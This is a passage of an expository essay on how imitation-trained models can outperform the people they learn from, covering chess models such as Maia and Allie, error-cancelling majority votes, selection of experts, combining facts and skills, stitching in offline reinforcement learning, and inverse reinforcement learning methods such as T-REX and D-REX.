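Whether the third model failed may also depend on how the ratings were calculated. Zhang and colleagues estimated their models' ratings from games against three levels of Stockfish, not against people. They had first estimated Stockfish's rating at each level from several hundred games against Maia programs on Lichess. They put the weakest level at 1552, give or take 45 points, and the other two at 1842 and 2142. A model rated 1450 should score about 36 percent against the first, 10 percent against the second and 2 percent against the third, so most of the information about its strength comes from its 100 games against the weakest level.

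The Maia programs may not be a stable reference either. A Lichess forum post, *why is there rating deflation on lichess*, reports that all three Maia programs on the site had lost more than 100 rating points in three years. This is weak evidence, but a shift of that size would matter for the model capped at 1500, which might have passed its cap on a slightly different scale. The shift couldn't explain a gain of 450 points, and it couldn't explain the effect of temperature, because the models faced the same opponents at every setting.

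Time pressure is harder to rule out. Many games on Lichess give each player only a few minutes, and a player who runs out of time loses. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the fastest games and any moves made with less than 30 seconds remaining, because players short of time may move at random. Zhang and colleagues mention no such filter and don't say which speeds of game they used, although Lichess rates players separately at each speed.

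A player's rating reflects hurried moves and games lost on the clock, while the model played without a clock. Some of its advantage may come from the lack of time pressure, and the same people might also have exceeded their ratings with more time to think. Losses on the clock can't be the main explanation, since they would also have made the model look stronger than its sources at a temperature of 1. But hurried blunders are the kind of scattered error that a vote removes. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing these blunders and how much from removing mistakes people make after careful thought.

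### How strongly the Maia models play

The Maia project built chess models to play like people rather than to win. Each of its nine models learned from 12 million games within one rating range, from the 1100s to the 1900s, and plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, without looking ahead. This is equivalent to sampling moves in the limit as temperature approaches zero, and Maia did it four years before the transcendence paper.

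Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues noticed the same effect when they released the models on Lichess. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, they write that each model plays above the rating range it trained on. They compare playing the weakest model to facing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

Later ratings support this for the weakest model. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives it a rating of 1487 for blitz, games of a few minutes a side, and a later Lichess profile shows 1446. *ChessArena* (2025) puts it at about 1600 on platforms where people play, although ratings from different sites aren't directly comparable. Even the lowest of these is about 250 points above the top of the range it trained on. The model trained on players rated in the 1900s, however, has a Lichess blitz rating of 1686, more than 200 points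 below its training range.

The training data for these two models differ by 800 rating points, but the models' Lichess ratings differ by only 240. A straight line between the two models would put the break-even point at about 1600, near where Zhang and colleagues' third model failed. The similarity is interesting because the two projects used different kinds of network and only the Maia models were given the board position, but the ratings may come from different dates.

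A lack of diversity can't explain the strongest Maia model's result. If its demonstrators had agreed on every move, the vote would have changed nothing, and a perfect copy would have played at their level. The 200-point shortfall must have another cause. One possibility is that strong players look several moves ahead, and a network that picks a move in one step may not be able to reproduce the result. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested a model called Allie that learned only from human games. Allie roughly matched opponents rated 2500 when it could search through possible continuations, and did much worse without search. Opponents may also exploit a program that always plays its most probable move, since a winning line that works once will probably work again. The rating deflation described on the forum could also account for some of the shortfall.

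Newer networks may need less help from search. *Chessformer* (2026), which presents a third generation of Maia, reports that the new model predicts human moves better than earlier methods that use search, with the largest gains at very high skill levels. This suggests that part of the earlier models' difficulty with strong play came from their networks rather than from imitation itself, although predicting strong players' moves isn't the same as winning games.

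### How far chess players share their mistakes

*Chessformer* also gives a reason to expect voting to help weak players most. Even its new model predicts the moves of weak and intermediate players only about half the time, and the paper suggests that their play is too inconsistent for a model to do much better. Voting helps when play is inconsistent, provided the inconsistency is mostly in the mistakes.

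But not all of the mistakes are random. When a player made a terrible mistake, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicted the exact move more than 25 percent of the time (CSSLab, 2020). CSSLab, the research group behind Maia, had considered it possible that weaker players simply mix good moves with random blunders, which would have been impossible to predict. Maia's prediction is the move to which it assigns the highest probability, so in the positions where it predicted the blunder, a vote would have repeated the mistake.

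The same figure also means that in up to three quarters of these cases, the model's first choice was a different move, though not necessarily a good one. This is probably why voting works in chess despite the shared errors. Players rated 1000 share many bad habits, but their worst mistakes are usually not the most popular move in the position.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found a related pattern in positions that many people had faced. They trained a network to predict whether more than 10 percent of players would blunder in a given position, and it was right 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So some positions are difficult for many people, which makes their errors correlated. A vote can still pick the good move in such a position, for example if 40 percent of players go wrong but split among five different bad moves.

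### Giving some voters more weight

A simple vote gives careless people as much weight as careful ones, which wastes information if the model can distinguish them. This is a practical problem when people are paid to label training data. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, argue that a language model trained with equal weight on everyone's labels learns the errors of unreliable labelers.

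Their method needs to know who gave each label, but not who is good at the task. It assumes that person $i$ gives the model's answer with some reliability $\beta_i$ and otherwise guesses among the $K$ options:

$$P(\text{label } y) = \beta_i\,P_\theta(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}.$$

Here $P_\theta(y)$ is the model's probability for $y$. Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities $\beta_i$ together. Someone gets a high $\beta_i$ if their labels fit a pattern that the model can also find in other people's labels. Someone whose labels fit no pattern gets a low $\beta_i$ and has little influence on what the model learns.

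Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on labels from real crowd workers, who had judged, for example, whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack. On the three datasets where workers varied widely in quality, their method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The alternatives included training on the majority vote. The researchers had exaggerated the differences between workers by selecting the most and least reliable ones from each dataset. The method also held up when simulated workers made systematic mistakes, but each worker's mistake was different. If most workers shared a misconception, it would look like a pattern worth learning, and the workers who were right would look unreliable.

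### Whether a vote is still imitation

One could object that a model sampled at a low temperature isn't imitating anyone. At the junction in the earlier example, where 80 percent of drivers turned left, a model that always turns left doesn't reproduce what the drivers did. On this view, Proposition 1 still holds, and the chess models beat their sources because someone modified them after training.

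The objection is correct about Proposition 1, which concerns sampling from the learned distribution. But "imitation" can also mean matching the demonstrator's action in each situation as often as possible. In the junction example, a model that samples from the learned distribution matches a randomly chosen driver 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time, while one that always turns left matches 80 percent of the time. By this measure, the model with the lowest temperature is the better imitator. The Maia team used this measure and chose the most probable move because it wanted to predict people accurately, not to play well.

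Changing the temperature also adds no information about which answers are good. The same rule applies to every question, so it amplifies a popular mistake as readily as a popular correct answer. It relies on the assumption that the right answer is usually more common than any particular wrong one, which the data can't confirm. This assumption proved good enough for chess players, but only playing the games could show that.

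Voting also discards rare good answers along with rare bad ones. If one player in twenty sees a brilliant sacrifice and the rest make a safe move, a model at a temperature near zero will always make the safe move. Frisoni and colleagues think models trained on large mixed populations have this problem and suppress rare but effective strategies. The lost variety matters more if later models learn from the model's output.

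### Better play without new ideas

Zhang and colleagues write that denoising "does not offer any evidence" that a model could produce solutions a human expert could not devise. They add that they have shown only the removal of errors, not novel abstract reasoning.

The arithmetic supports this reading. The most common answer to a question the demonstrators have answered is one that at least one of them gave. A vote can therefore never score higher than their pooled knowledge, which is the score they would get if every question that any of them could answer went to someone who knew the answer. The vote reaches that score only if the right answer is the most popular one whenever any demonstrator knows it.

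A long task can make this limit less visible. A chess game involves dozens of decisions, and a player rated 1000 may be able to find the right move at each of them on a good day but almost never finds them all in one game. If such a player gets each of 40 decisions right 95 percent of the time, they play 13 percent of games without a mistake. A model that is right 99 percent of the time does so in 67 percent of games. The model can therefore regularly play whole games that the player would hardly ever produce, even if the player could find each of its moves.

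## Copying the right person and combining what different people know

A majority vote fails when most people share a mistake, but an imitator can still do well if those people write little about the subject. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90 percent of legal questions and 30 percent of medical ones, while a doctor is right on 30 percent of legal questions and 90 percent of medical ones. Each averages 60 percent on a test with equal numbers of both. An imitator trained on their answers repeats each person's answers in proportion to that person's share of the text on the subject. If the lawyer wrote 90 percent of the text on law, the imitator is right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84 percent of legal questions. If the doctor wrote 90 percent of the text on medicine, the imitator also gets 84 percent of medical questions right, so it averages 84 percent on the test, 24 points above either of them.

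The imitator samples from its learned distribution as it stands, with no lowered temperature and no information about who wrote what. In the grades of help set out earlier, this is the lowest, raw demonstrations. Abreu and colleagues call it skill selection, although the authors do the selecting when they write mostly about what they know. The result depends entirely on how well they do it:

| Share of the text on each subject that its expert wrote | Imitator's score |
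|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

If the lawyer and the doctor wrote equal amounts about each subject, the imitator scores 60 percent, as expected from the argument against exact imitation. If each wrote mostly about the other's subject, the imitator would do worse than both.

Most subjects have far more amateurs than experts. Suppose 100 people from 100 professions are each right 90 percent of the time on their own subject and 30 percent of the time on the others. If everyone writes 50 times as much about their own subject as about any other, the expert supplies only 50 of every 149 answers on it, or 34 percent. An imitator that gives answers in the same proportions is right about half the time. Each person averages only 31 percent across all 100 subjects, so the imitator beats everyone overall, though it scores 40 percentage points below the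 doctor on medicine.

### The condition for two experts

For two experts, $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues state a condition that must hold if the imitator is to beat both. Let $g(a \mid x)$ be the probability that expert $a$ wrote the answer to a question $x$ in the training data, and let $r_x(f_a)$ be that expert's expected score on the question. Their Theorem 2.1 is that transcendence requires

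$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0.$$

On legal questions, the lawyer is ahead by 0.6 in accuracy and by 0.8 in share of the text, and the product of these differences is 0.48. On medical questions, both differences are negative, so the product is again 0.48.

The proof is short. The imitator differs from expert $a$ only when it gives an answer taken from $b$, so its lead over $a$ is

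$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(b \mid x)\,(r_x(f_b) - r_x(f_a))\big],$$

and its lead over $b$ is the same expression with the letters exchanged. Transcendence means that both leads are positive. If they are, their sum is positive too, and the sum is the expression in the theorem. In the example, the imitator leads each expert by 0.24, which gives the total of 0.48.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a sum can be positive when one of its parts is negative. Suppose a senior lawyer is right on 90 percent of all questions, a junior is right on 60 percent, and the senior writes 90 percent of the text. The condition holds because the expression is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. But the imitator scores 87 percent, less than the senior, because the junior's answers never improve on the senior's. A sufficient condition is that both leads are positive, which roughly means that each expert is the better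 one on the questions where the imitator relies on them.

The theorem's formula doesn't quite measure what Abreu and colleagues describe in words, a correlation between writing more about a question and being better at it. In the example of the two lawyers, the difference in how much they write and the difference in how good they are both stay the same from question to question, so there is nothing to correlate, yet the formula gives a positive value.

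### Experts who guess outside their field

Zhang and colleagues had already proved a result about specialists, but they assumed that everyone answers every kind of question equally often. In their Proposition 4, the questions fall into separate subjects, and each expert is perfect on one subject and picks at random on the others. If the test covers at least two of the subjects, an imitator at a low enough temperature beats every expert.

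In an example with two experts and four options per question, each expert specializes in half the questions. The specialist always answers correctly, and the other expert guesses at random and is right a quarter of the time. The learned distribution therefore puts 62.5 percent on the right answer and 12.5 percent on each wrong one. Sampling from it gives the right answer 62.5 percent of the time, which matches each expert's average, while choosing the most probable answer is right every time.

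The advantage is harder to gain when there are many subjects. With 100 experts on 100 subjects and ten options per question, the one specialist raises the right answer's probability to 10.9 percent, while each wrong answer has 9.9 percent. At a temperature of 0.1, the imitator is right only 23 percent of the time. To answer reliably, it needs a much lower temperature and enough data to detect a difference of one percentage point.

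It is also convenient to assume that the non-specialists guess at random, because if all 99 believed the same myth, the myth would win the vote. An imitator can still do well on such a question if the believers rarely write about it.

### A test with invented facts

Abreu and colleagues tested selection on the network of invented facts that they also used for voting. It contains about 54,500 facts, which they divided into 5,000 clusters of related ones, or about 11 facts per cluster. Each simulated expert had the right version of either 1 percent or 10 percent of the facts, with an accuracy $s$ that varied from cluster to cluster. When writing about one of the invented people or places, an expert included each fact with probability

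$$\alpha s + (1 - \alpha).$$

At $\alpha = 1$, experts never mention facts from clusters where their accuracy is zero, and at $\alpha = 0$ they would write about everything equally. The experiment used values between 0.8 and 1. With enough experts, the model was nearly perfectly accurate even when each expert had only 1 percent of the facts right, and its accuracy rose steadily with $\alpha$.

Experts can write a lot of bad text even at $\alpha = 0.8$, which may sound like strong specialisation. For example, an expert who is always right on 1 percent of the facts and always wrong on the rest would write down every fact they have right and a fifth of those they have wrong, so only about 5 percent of their statements would be correct. Sampling from such data would give mostly wrong answers, but the model could still find the right ones by voting if the errors were scattered.

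This makes it hard to say how much of the success came from selection alone. Abreu and colleagues introduce selection as the solution for mistakes that non-experts share, but they don't describe making the experts share any in this experiment. Voting probably contributed at the lower values of $\alpha$ if the wrong versions of a fact differed between experts and the model gave its most probable answer, as it did by default in the voting experiment. At $\alpha = 1$, where experts mostly write what is true, selection alone explains the result.

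If the lawyer and the doctor write equally about both subjects, their choice of subject doesn't show whom to trust on each, but knowing who wrote each answer might help. Ghiasvand and colleagues' method for paid labelers, which learns whose labels to trust, has a version for several tasks. It keeps a separate reliability value for each person on each task, so it can rate the lawyer high for law and low for medicine. On five question-answering benchmarks with simulated labelers, the method beat training that ignored the labelers' identities in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5 percentage points on average. But someone has to add information that bare demonstrations lack, namely who wrote each answer and, for the version with several tasks, which task each question belongs to.

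### Asking for a stronger player

Chess records include a more direct label, the players' ratings. A model given the ratings before the moves can learn how play changes with skill, and a user can then ask for the highest level. Even if this works perfectly, the model reproduces the average play of people at that level. It plays better than a model trained on everyone's games without ratings. To beat the strongest players in the data, it must also remove their errors or extend the trend between rating and play beyond the highest ratings in the data.

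Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine separate Maia models with one network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. They tested whether its predictions improved consistently with rating by raising the rating step by step and checking whether the probability of the correct move increased each time. It did in 27 percent of positions, compared with 1 percent for the separate models. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22 percent of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6 percent. The ratings therefore affect the model's predictions, but these tests did not measure how well it plays. Users also cannot ask Maia-2 for a higher level of play than its data contains, because its top rating category is "over 2000", which groups strong club players with grandmasters.

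Allie, the chess model that learned only from human games, has a scale without such a gap at the top. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues represented a rating $k$ as a blend of a learned "weak" marker, standing for 500, and a learned "strong" marker, standing for 3000:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}.$$

A request for a 2500 rating is therefore a blend of one fifth weak and four fifths strong. Blending lets the model use what it learns at one rating for nearby ratings, some of which have few games.

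The training data contained players rated 2500, so Allie could have played at that level without outperforming its sources. But when it was asked to play at 2500 and always chose its most probable move, it performed at about 2260 against opponents rated 2500, and it lost three quarters of its games against players above 2400. When set to its opponent's level and sampled at a temperature of 1, it performed at 2136. Only the version that searched through possible continuations, and searched longer where a human would think longer, reached 2528. The rating label made Allie choose the moves that strong players tend to choose, but the label didn't replace the calculation behind those moves.

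Some models largely ignore a label giving the player's rating. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes a language model trained on chess games and writing about chess. Changing the rating in its prompt barely changed the quality of its moves, and the paper suggests that neglecting the rating can lead a model to learn an average policy for all levels. Training teaches a model to use the rating only as far as it helps predict the next move, and strong and weak players choose the same move in many positions.

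A model's behaviour is less predictable outside the range of its training data. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) describes a chess model that takes written requests, including a rating. Its move probabilities shifted fairly smoothly as the requested rating changed, but when the rating was far below any in the training data, the model drifted back towards stronger play. Siu and Istead attribute this to the model's core, a frozen network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which they had adapted with a relatively small amount of human play. Leela is an open-source reproduction of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, so UniMaia isn't a pure imitator. When a request falls outside the training data, a model has to rely on whatever else it learned, which may move its play in the opposite direction from the request.

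Training a model further on one strong player's games is another way to try to make it stronger. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, started with a model that had learned from players rated at least 1800 and trained it further on games between players rated at least 2200. This raised its strength from 1837 to 1890, measured against a weakened version of Stockfish. (These strength figures are on the engine's own scale and aren't comparable with human ratings.) He then made 14 copies and trained each on the online games of one top player, past or present. Thirteen of the copies became better at predicting their player's moves, but all 14 stayed within 40 points of the model they were copied from. The copy that moved closest to its player, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, fell to 1850.

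This resembles the language models that learned ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. A few thousand games are enough to copy a player's preferences, because these show up in thousands of ordinary moves, but not enough to copy the player's ability to look ahead in positions that hardly ever repeat.

These results don't show whether requesting a rating above those in the data would work. Allie was asked to play only at levels in its data, and UniMaia's notable failure came from requesting too low a rating. The original chess transcendence result is still better evidence that an imitator can outperform its source, and it used a lower temperature instead of a rating label.

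### Asking for a better result

A similar method labels recordings with how well they turned out. During training, the model is given the total reward that the demonstrator went on to collect after each point in the recording, and it learns to predict the demonstrator's next action. Afterward, a user enters a high number and lets the model act. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model this way in *Decision Transformer*. They reported that in the Atari game Seaquest, asking for a score above the best in the dataset could produce one, but they described the model as only sometimes capable of this.

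One reason to expect mixed results is that a good outcome can come from a good decision or from luck, and the label doesn't distinguish them. Suppose people choose between a safe option that always pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Everyone who received 10 had gambled. A model asked for 10, which is well within the data, therefore always gambles and earns 1 on average, while a model asked for 5 takes the safe option and earns 5.

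Chess results are misleading in a similar way, because a win depends partly on the opponent. A reckless attack may appear in many won games only because weak opponents failed to defend against it. Ratings have less of this problem because they average over many games, but they are less useful for judging any particular move.

These labels give the learner more information than demonstrations alone, and an outcome label is close to a reward. But the learner still doesn't test anything itself, so it can't discover that an attack fails against good defence unless the recordings include enough games where the attack failed.

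### Questions that need two experts

Selecting the right person doesn't work when no single person knows the whole answer, as in the earlier example where one expert knew someone's employer and another knew the employer's city. To outperform the experts on such questions, an imitator must combine what they wrote, which Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization.

In their experiment, each simulated expert knew a single cluster of facts and had no false beliefs. They trained a language model with a billion parameters on 6 million paragraphs of single facts, which it learned almost perfectly. They also included 80,000 statements that linked two facts from the same cluster, to teach the model what a two-step question looks like. They then tested the model on about 65,000 two-step questions whose two facts came from different clusters, so no expert could have answered any of them.

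| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Baseline shortcut | 20% |
| Single facts and two-step examples | 34% |
| The same, with varied phrasing | 37% |
| Intermediate step written out | Over 60% |

The shortcut in the first row is to look only at the second half of the question and name the most common answer of the right type. If many of the firms are in one city, for example, that city is a fair guess for any question about where someone works. The model scored 34 percent, well above the shortcut's score, so it had learned to combine at least some facts from different experts. But it still missed two thirds of the questions, even though it had almost all the necessary facts.

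Adding more two-step examples helped steadily, but the number available is limited because experts can only supply examples from their own field. Varying the wording of the single facts raised accuracy by three points, while doing the same for the two-step examples made no difference. Abreu and colleagues report that preliminary tests suggested a larger model wouldn't help much either.

They explain why a model might learn to combine facts at all with an argument about simplicity. A learner could store the answer to every two-step question in its training data as a separate entry, which takes $|D|$ entries. Or it could store each of the $|F|$ single facts once and look up two in a row, which takes $|F|$ entries plus some fixed overhead $\kappa$ for chaining the lookups. A learner that prefers the smaller solution chooses chaining when

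$$|D| > |F| + \kappa.$$

Chaining is the simpler solution, and it also works for pairs of facts that never appeared together, so an imitator that uses it can answer questions no expert could.

The numbers in the experiment seem to favour chaining. There were 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, and the model had to store the single facts anyway because other paragraphs contained them. If training a real network favoured simple solutions as the argument assumes, the model should have answered nearly all the test questions. It answered 34 percent, which suggests that chaining two lookups inside a network is much harder than the fixed overhead allows for, or that training doesn't reliably find the smallest solution.

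Writing out the intermediate step avoids most of this difficulty. When asked which award the screenwriter of a certain film received, the model first writes the screenwriter's name and then the award. After the first step, the remaining question is one that some expert has already answered. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns combination back into selection, since each step now has its own expert. The model was still imitating, because its training examples included the intermediate step.

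Even then, over 60 percent is well below the 96 percent we would expect if each of two steps succeeded 98 percent of the time. The model completed single facts almost perfectly when the question named the subject, so it must have had trouble with something else, such as identifying the first step when the question stated it only indirectly.

Other research has found the same weakness in models trained on ordinary text. Abreu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Press and colleagues, which measured how often models answered both parts of a question correctly but got the combined question wrong. The rate didn't fall as the models grew. The study predates current models, many of which write out long chains of reasoning, so it is better evidence about how models combine facts in a single step than about what they can do when they reason at length.

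### Combining skills

People combine abilities as well as facts. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) explain mathematically how a model might do this. They treat each piece of text as drawing on a few randomly chosen skills, such as using a metaphor or following a chain of causes. A model can predict the text well only if it handles all of those skills. Starting from the observed trend that larger models make fewer prediction errors, they show that competence at combinations of skills should improve along with competence at single skills, even if the training data doesn't contain every combination.

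The argument relies on skills being mixed more or less at random, but in real text they aren't. Legal reasoning often appears with formal language and rarely with slapstick, so a model may get much less training on some combinations than the theory assumes.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) designed a test called *Skill-Mix* to look for such combinations. The model has to write a short text on a randomly chosen topic, using several randomly chosen skills. With 100 skills and 100 topics, there are about 7.5 billion ways to choose five skills and a topic, so the training data probably contains no example of most of them. GPT-4 produced acceptable texts with five skills often enough that Yu and colleagues concluded it wasn't just repeating combinations from its training data.

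Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills. The models then got better at combining four or five skills, even though this training included no examples of that. This agrees with the two-step experiment, where examples of combination within one field also helped the model combine across fields.

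But a combination can be new without being hard for people. A competent writer who understood all five skills could probably produce the same short text given a little time, so a chatbot that produces it has only matched the writer. To outperform everyone it learned from, a model would have to combine skills that no single person has all of. *Skill-Mix* doesn't test this, because many educated people share the skills it uses. GPT-4 had also been trained on human feedback, so its result can't be attributed to imitation alone. The two-step experiment is much narrower, but it provides cleaner evidence on both points.

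### Joining parts of different journeys

A similar problem arises when the demonstrations are sequences of actions. Suppose one courier's records show trips from Ashby to Birch to Cole, and another's show trips from Dale to Birch to Elm. Nobody has driven from Ashby to Elm, but the route can be pieced together from the first courier's leg from Ashby to Birch and the second's from Birch to Elm.

A model that sees only the current town and the destination can do part of the job. At Birch, with Elm as the destination, it copies the second courier. But no recorded trip to Elm started at Ashby, so if two roads lead out of Ashby, the model has no example of which one to take and has to guess from trips to other places.

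Offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recordings that include rewards, solves this by working backwards. It first finds that Elm can be reached from Birch, so it gives Birch a high value for anyone going to Elm. Then it finds that one of the roads out of Ashby leads to Birch, so it gives that road a high value too. Researchers call this joining of separate recordings "stitching". The learner needs to know which outcomes are good, but it can outperform every demonstrator without trying anything itself.

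Imitation methods don't have this backward step. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods that learn to predict actions from a state and a goal could stitch anyway, using datasets they built for *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*. They found that these methods generally failed, and they argued that larger datasets and models wouldn't be enough to fix this. In the courier example, more recordings of the same trips would still not include one from Ashby to Elm. Artificial examples did help. These were made by giving part of one recording a goal from another that passed through a similar state, which is like telling the model that the first courier, on reaching Birch, could have gone on to Elm.

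Language models can have the same trouble with paths. Abreu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wang, Shen and colleagues in which transformers, the kind of model behind current chatbots, learned from paths through a network of points. The transformers couldn't work out a complete path when they had only seen its segments separately.

How much a model can combine from different people depends partly on its input. Tang and colleagues gave Maia-2 only the current position on the chessboard, so two games that reach the same position by different routes count as examples of the same situation. A model that reads the whole list of moves has to learn that they are equivalent. Leaving out the history makes combining easier but discards any useful information in it. Chess loses little because the position shows nearly everything that matters for the next move. A courier's records, however, might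 leave out that the road to Elm requires a permit which only the second courier has. The first courier's van would then follow a route that looks fine in the records and get stopped on the way.

### Recombination and discovery

All these successes use material that was already in the demonstrations. The two-step answers follow from facts that two experts wrote down, and the experts could have found those answers by talking to each other. The drive to Elm uses only roads that someone has taken. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't capture "skill discovery", which they leave to future work.

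Recombination can still produce things that nobody would have found in practice, because two experts may never meet or may not realise that their facts are related. Populations in Miu and Morgan's simulation made good progress by mixing steps from existing solutions, but they had those solutions' scores to guide them. An imitator without scores can produce new combinations just as easily, but it can't tell which are worth keeping.

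The boundary between recombination and discovery is not sharp. One could call an answer a recombination if it follows from what people have already written, given unlimited time to work it out. A proof of a famous open problem would then be a recombination, since it follows from textbook axioms. Most people would call it a discovery, because the hard part is finding the right sequence of steps among so many possible ones. A model that can reliably chain two facts is nowhere near able to find such a proof, even though both tasks combine known pieces.

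Other questions can't be answered from existing data, no matter how long one thinks. If nobody has tested whether a new compound is toxic, and the answer can't be worked out by combining what is already known, someone has to run the test.

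## Inferring what demonstrators were trying to do

Suppose someone throws ten balls at a basket and misses every time, some short and some long. A learner that copied the throws would miss too, but one that worked out where the basket was could aim at it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference as asking why an expert behaves in a certain way, instead of how. To outperform the thrower, the learner also has to be able to throw, and that ability has to come from something other than the demonstrations, such as practice or earlier training.

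### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. For example, Marta can walk to work by three routes, and she always goes through the park:

| Route | Minutes | Busy roads to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Main street | 10 | 3 |
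| Park | 14 | 1 |
| Canal | 20 | 0 |

The learner needs a description of the options and their consequences, which here is the table, and a general form for the reward. Suppose Marta loses one point for each minute and $k$ points for each crossing, where $k$ is unknown. The learner then looks for values of $k$ that make her choice the best. The park scores $-14-k$, main street $-10-3k$ and the canal $-20$, so the park scores highest if $k$ is between 2 and 6.

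Finally, the learner searches for the behaviour that scores highest under the reward it has inferred. There may be a footpath Marta has never noticed that takes 12 minutes and crosses one road. It beats the other three routes for every $k$ between 2 and 6, so the learner takes it. A learner that cloned Marta's choices would keep walking through the park.

Realistic tasks involve long sequences of states, but the steps are the same. The reward for a state is often a weighted sum of its features, $R(s) = w^T\phi(s)$, and the learner looks for weights $w$ that satisfy

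$$w^T(\Phi_{\pi} - \Phi_{\pi'}) \ge 0$$

for every alternative policy $\pi'$. Here $\Phi_\pi$ is the expected total of each feature when the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ is in control.

Many rewards usually pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. The learner therefore needs another rule to choose one reward, but it can sometimes improve on the demonstrator without choosing. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can outperform its demonstrator if it knows which features are good and which are bad. For example, Marta's footpath is quicker than the park route and has no more crossings, so it is better however much she dislikes crossing roads.

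The method's weak point is that it assumes the demonstrator chose well. If Marta always took the canal because she had misread a map, the same calculation would imply that she would walk at least six extra minutes to avoid a single crossing. Brown and colleagues criticise earlier methods for typically seeking a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal. A learner that pursues such a reward will behave much like the demonstrator, including making the same mistakes.

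### Aims and mistakes look alike

Inferring what people want is harder when they may make mistakes. Marta's daily walk along the canal has at least three explanations. She may dislike crossing roads and have chosen her route well. She may want to arrive quickly and have misread the map. Or she may want to arrive quickly but always choose the slowest route. The last explanation is absurd, but all three predict the same walk tomorrow, so watching her for longer won't show which is right.

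This objection applies to any attempt to infer aims from behaviour alone. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, cite two proofs that behaviour can't reveal the true reward without additional information. Ng and Russell proved this in 2000 for demonstrators who act optimally, and Armstrong and Mindermann in 2018 for those who don't. The 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, shows that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. "Marta does what she wants" is simpler than an explanation that also lists her mistakes, and if it is true, an imitator can't improve on what she does.

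So the learner has to assume something about how people err. One common assumption is that people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In a standard version, the probability of choosing an option depends on its score $U$:

$$P(\text{option}) \propto e^{\beta U}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better options. If Marta takes the park on 60 percent of days, main street on 30 percent and the canal on 10 percent, the only values that fit are a $k$ of about 2.6 and a $\beta$ of about 0.53. Her lapses make the estimate of $k$ more precise, since always taking the park only placed it between 2 and 6. But if she takes the canal because she misreads a sign, and not because of the random lapses that $\beta$ describes, the estimate is wrong, and we can't detect the error from the frequencies.

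Other methods assume that most demonstrations come from experts and treat the unusual ones as mistakes. Like a majority vote, this approach fails when most demonstrators share a misconception.

Asking people to compare attempts may also help, assuming they can recognise a better attempt even if they can't produce one. If Marta would choose a 9-minute route with one crossing over a 5-minute route with two, then $k$ must be at least 4, which halves the range. Brown and colleagues calculate that if comparisons ruled out possible rewards at random, seven would remove 99 percent of the ambiguity. Real comparisons aren't random, but the calculation shows why a few can remove much of the ambiguity.

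### Learning a reward from rankings

T-REX, or Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, is the method that Brown and colleagues built on this idea. It starts with a small set of recordings ranked from worst to best, which need to show only the states and not the actions. A neural network gives every state a reward, and training pushes the total for a better recording above the total for a worse one. If $\hat J_i$ and $\hat J_j$ are the totals for a worse recording $i$ and a better recording $j$, the loss is

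$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat J_j}}{e^{\hat J_i}+e^{\hat J_j}}.$$

If the network gives the better recording 3 points and the worse one 1, the loss is 0.13, but it rises to 2.13 if the scores are swapped. Since a dozen recordings make only 66 pairs, T-REX mostly trains on thousands of pairs of short clips. A reinforcement learning program then trains in the environment to maximise the learned reward.

A reward learned this way can apply to behaviour that nobody demonstrated. If three simulated robots run 1, 2 and 3 metres and are ranked in that order, from worst to best, a reward for moving forward explains the ranking and also implies that 10 metres would be better. For the video game Space Invaders, the learned reward was highest for a screen with no aliens left and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstration had cleared the screen.

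The rankings are information that bare demonstrations lack. Brown and colleagues removed the need for them with D-REX, or Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, which makes its own:

1. Clone the demonstrator's behaviour.
2. Run the clone many times, replacing a varying share of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank the runs on the assumption that less noise means better performance.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking, as in T-REX, and practise to maximise it.

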